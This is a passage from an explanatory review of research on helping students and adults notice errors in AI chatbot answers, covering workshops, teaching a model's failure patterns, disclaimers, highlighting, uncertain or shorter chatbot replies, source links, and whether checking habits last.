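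Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini, to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils didn't know that some of the prompts were missing important information. Those who had attended the workshop accepted the incomplete prompts 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the others. The gap was smaller for complete prompts (74.4% against 79.2%). After accepting an incomplete prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct, and their own final answers scored slightly higher (11.4 out of 20 against 10.3).

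This pattern is much better than the one in Estonia, because the workshop mostly changed how pupils handled bad prompts rather than good ones. But *d′*, measured here by which prompts pupils accepted, did not rise significantly (0.53 against 0.28). Clerc and colleagues think the workshop mainly helped pupils act on a problem once they had noticed it. That would be useful, since the Estonian students could hardly have missed a weight of −200 grams if they read the solution.

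The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been less keen than those who took it. The pupils had the chatbot throughout, so the trial measured how well they used it, not what they could do alone. The workshop also didn't cover checking facts against other sources, which a student needs to do to catch a false definition.

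Neither pupils' attitudes to AI nor their ratings of how well they monitored their own thinking predicted how they handled the chatbot or how they scored. This is a problem for the studies of younger children, which mostly record what children say. In *AI just keeps guessing* (2025), children watched AI fail at visual puzzles that the children themselves found easy. They began confident in the AI but were soon shouting in disbelief. When they helped the AI rather than only watching, they explained its mistakes in more sophisticated ways. These findings are evidence of how the children thought about AI, but they leave open whether the children would catch a mistake in its comments on their homework.

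Children who call a chatbot trustworthy may not mean that it is accurate. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, 115 pupils aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots and chose, among other things, how confident the chatbots should sound. Those aged 10 to 13 chose higher confidence than those aged 14 to 18. Some children deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what they were built to do. A school that asks 11-year-olds whether they trust its feedback tool may misread their answers.

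The software also had a button that sent any reply to a second model for checking. The researchers analysed the children's designs and beliefs, but did not test whether this button or the planted false answers made the children better at noticing errors. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes a coding tutor with a similar mode, in which the student gives instructions in ordinary language and the AI deliberately writes code with subtle mistakes for the student to review. A fair test of such exercises with school pupils would give them new errors weeks later, in an ordinary assignment, with no hint that anything was wrong.

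### Teaching people where the model fails

A warning is more informative if it names the tasks the model is bad at. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues used software to find patterns in an LLM's mistakes, turned the patterns into advice on when to avoid the model, and taught the advice to people who then answered questions with the model's help. Their accuracy did not improve. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

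One possibility was that the mistakes had no pattern worth teaching. To test this, Stringham and colleagues sorted questions by topic and counted a topic as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of the questions in it wrong. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such topics, which together contained 37.6% of its errors.

The two Munich exercises with the most errors would probably pass the same test, with a coverage of 38% and about as many faulty comments as sound ones. Telling students to distrust the AI on those two exercises would have spared them many bad comments and lost them few good ones. A lecturer could correct the prompt instead, so such advice is more useful for chatbots that students use on their own.

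The second possibility was that the software had described the patterns badly. The researchers had an LLM rate how closely the generated descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Descriptions from the 2023 method never averaged more than 3.25, and descriptions at that level tend to leave out important details. A simpler method, which gave an LLM all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, often scored close to 4. The people in the earlier study may therefore have learned vague or misleading rules.

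Finally, the earlier study may have measured the wrong thing. Someone who rightly distrusts the model on an anatomy question still has to answer it and may get it wrong, so accuracy can stay flat even if people have learned when to be careful. Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 adults, mostly doctoral students and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the patterns and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail, and the effect was large (0.88 standard deviations).

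The study had no comparison group, and people saw the same questions twice. They also improved on questions that fitted none of the patterns, from 0% to 63%, so something besides the patterns must have helped. On some subjects they got much worse. Correct predictions fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions that didn't match them.

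Such lessons also go out of date quickly. On the school maths problems, GPT-4o had only one topic worth teaching, and it covered 11.2% of the model's errors. As models improve, there may be fewer rules of this kind to learn, and a rule about last year's model could lead students to reject good answers from this year's. People in the study had to predict failures before seeing an answer. They did not have to find the false sentence in a fluent comment, which is a different skill.

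### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Changing the chatbot requires no lessons, and the change applies each time a student reads an answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three changes in an online experiment with 400 American adults. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone first, then again after seeing GPT-4o's advice, which the researchers had arranged to be right or wrong.

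Some people saw plain advice. Others saw the same advice with a sentence reminding them to verify it, or with the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red and pink. The last group saw an argument that left out the answer, so they had to infer it. The table covers only the logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| How the advice appeared | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
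|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer left out | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer both cut over-reliance significantly. But people with either change also seem to have rejected more of the right advice, though those increases were not statistically significant, so they were mostly just relying on the AI less. Only the reminder to verify significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice, and only on the logic questions. A reminder can improve judgment if it leads people to check, and people can check a logic answer using the question alone, but they can't check an estimate of the beans in a jar by rereading the advice.

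A student who has to judge a comment on Spearman's coefficient is somewhere in between, since the answer is in the textbook but not in the comment. A reminder that worked for four questions in ten minutes may become less effective over a school year. Bo and colleagues expect the reminder to work best for new or occasional users, because people learn to ignore a warning that always appears. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) adds that readers may take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the AI more.

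The other changes took more effort. In the jar task, people whose advice left out the final sum spent nearly twice as long on it as people with plain advice, relative to the time they had spent on their own estimates. Many ignored the advice. Highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. It is also hard to interpret, because the model's uncertainty may be high for a choice between two synonyms and low for a false claim, so the red falls on the wrong words.

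Everyone in this experiment committed to an answer before seeing the advice, as supporters of student checking recommend. People who saw plain advice still gave up their own answer for a wrong one more than half the time. Many of them weren't giving up a right answer, since only 36% of first answers to the logic questions were right. But on these questions, people's confidence rose more when they chose wrongly between their own answer and the AI's than when they chose correctly.

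### Uncertain chatbots, shorter answers and sources

Li, Song and colleagues found in an earlier study that learners reported only about 15% of a chatbot's errors. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), they tested two changes to the chatbot, meant to help learners who trusted it too much or had too much to read. They compared a version that always expressed uncertainty with one that gave shorter answers, in lessons on a science or maths subject.

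The uncertain chatbot led learners to adopt fewer of its wrong answers, but its effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's expressions of uncertainty have to be more credible, and that learners need support to keep studying when they stop using the chatbot. A chatbot that sounds unsure about everything gives learners no more information about a particular answer than the Estonian lesson did. Learners who stop using it have to find another explanation, and not all of them will make that effort.

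The shorter answers helped learners detect errors of logic, which readers can find in the text itself if it is short enough, but did not lead them to consult other sources more often. Shortening feedback would therefore probably help a student notice that a comment contradicts itself, but do little to help a student recognize that a short, clear definition is false. In a separate study, Friedman and Nyanyo (2026) suggest that length alone may not be enough to support critical thinking, and that medium-length explanations may sometimes work best. Cutting feedback on students' work too far would also remove the explanation they were meant to learn from.

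Links to sources address the false definition more directly because the reader can check them. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), earlier research found that explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources that people could verify reduced their reliance on wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people also followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The researchers suggest software that finds and highlights such contradictions. This might be needed because about half of the Estonian students followed solutions with visible contradictions.

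Researchers who study how students judge information write in Education Week (2025) that a few hours of instruction can make students pay more attention to where information comes from. Their group is now trying out lessons on prompting a chatbot to cite its sources. More attention to sources is a sensible first result, but a link can lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim, and students have to open and read the page to find that out.

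### Whether any of it lasts

Students who check well when software prompts them to may stop when the prompts disappear. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) tested for lasting effects of practising with AI. The researchers randomly divided 552 American adults into three groups to practise judging ten health claims. One group used an AI that gave its verdict first, another used an AI that showed the evidence first, and the third practised with sources. A median of eight days later, 474 of the participants judged sixteen new claims from evidence cards, without the AI.

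People who had seen the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the verdict first. Their odds of a correct judgment were about 21% lower, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. This does not support the idea that students learn to check if software makes them look at the reasons before the answer. However, the AI's verdicts were always correct, so people had no bad experiences to learn from. Every group had some practice, so the study also can't show whether any of them improved. Adults judging ten health claims may also have less reason to keep up a new habit than students who get comments every week.
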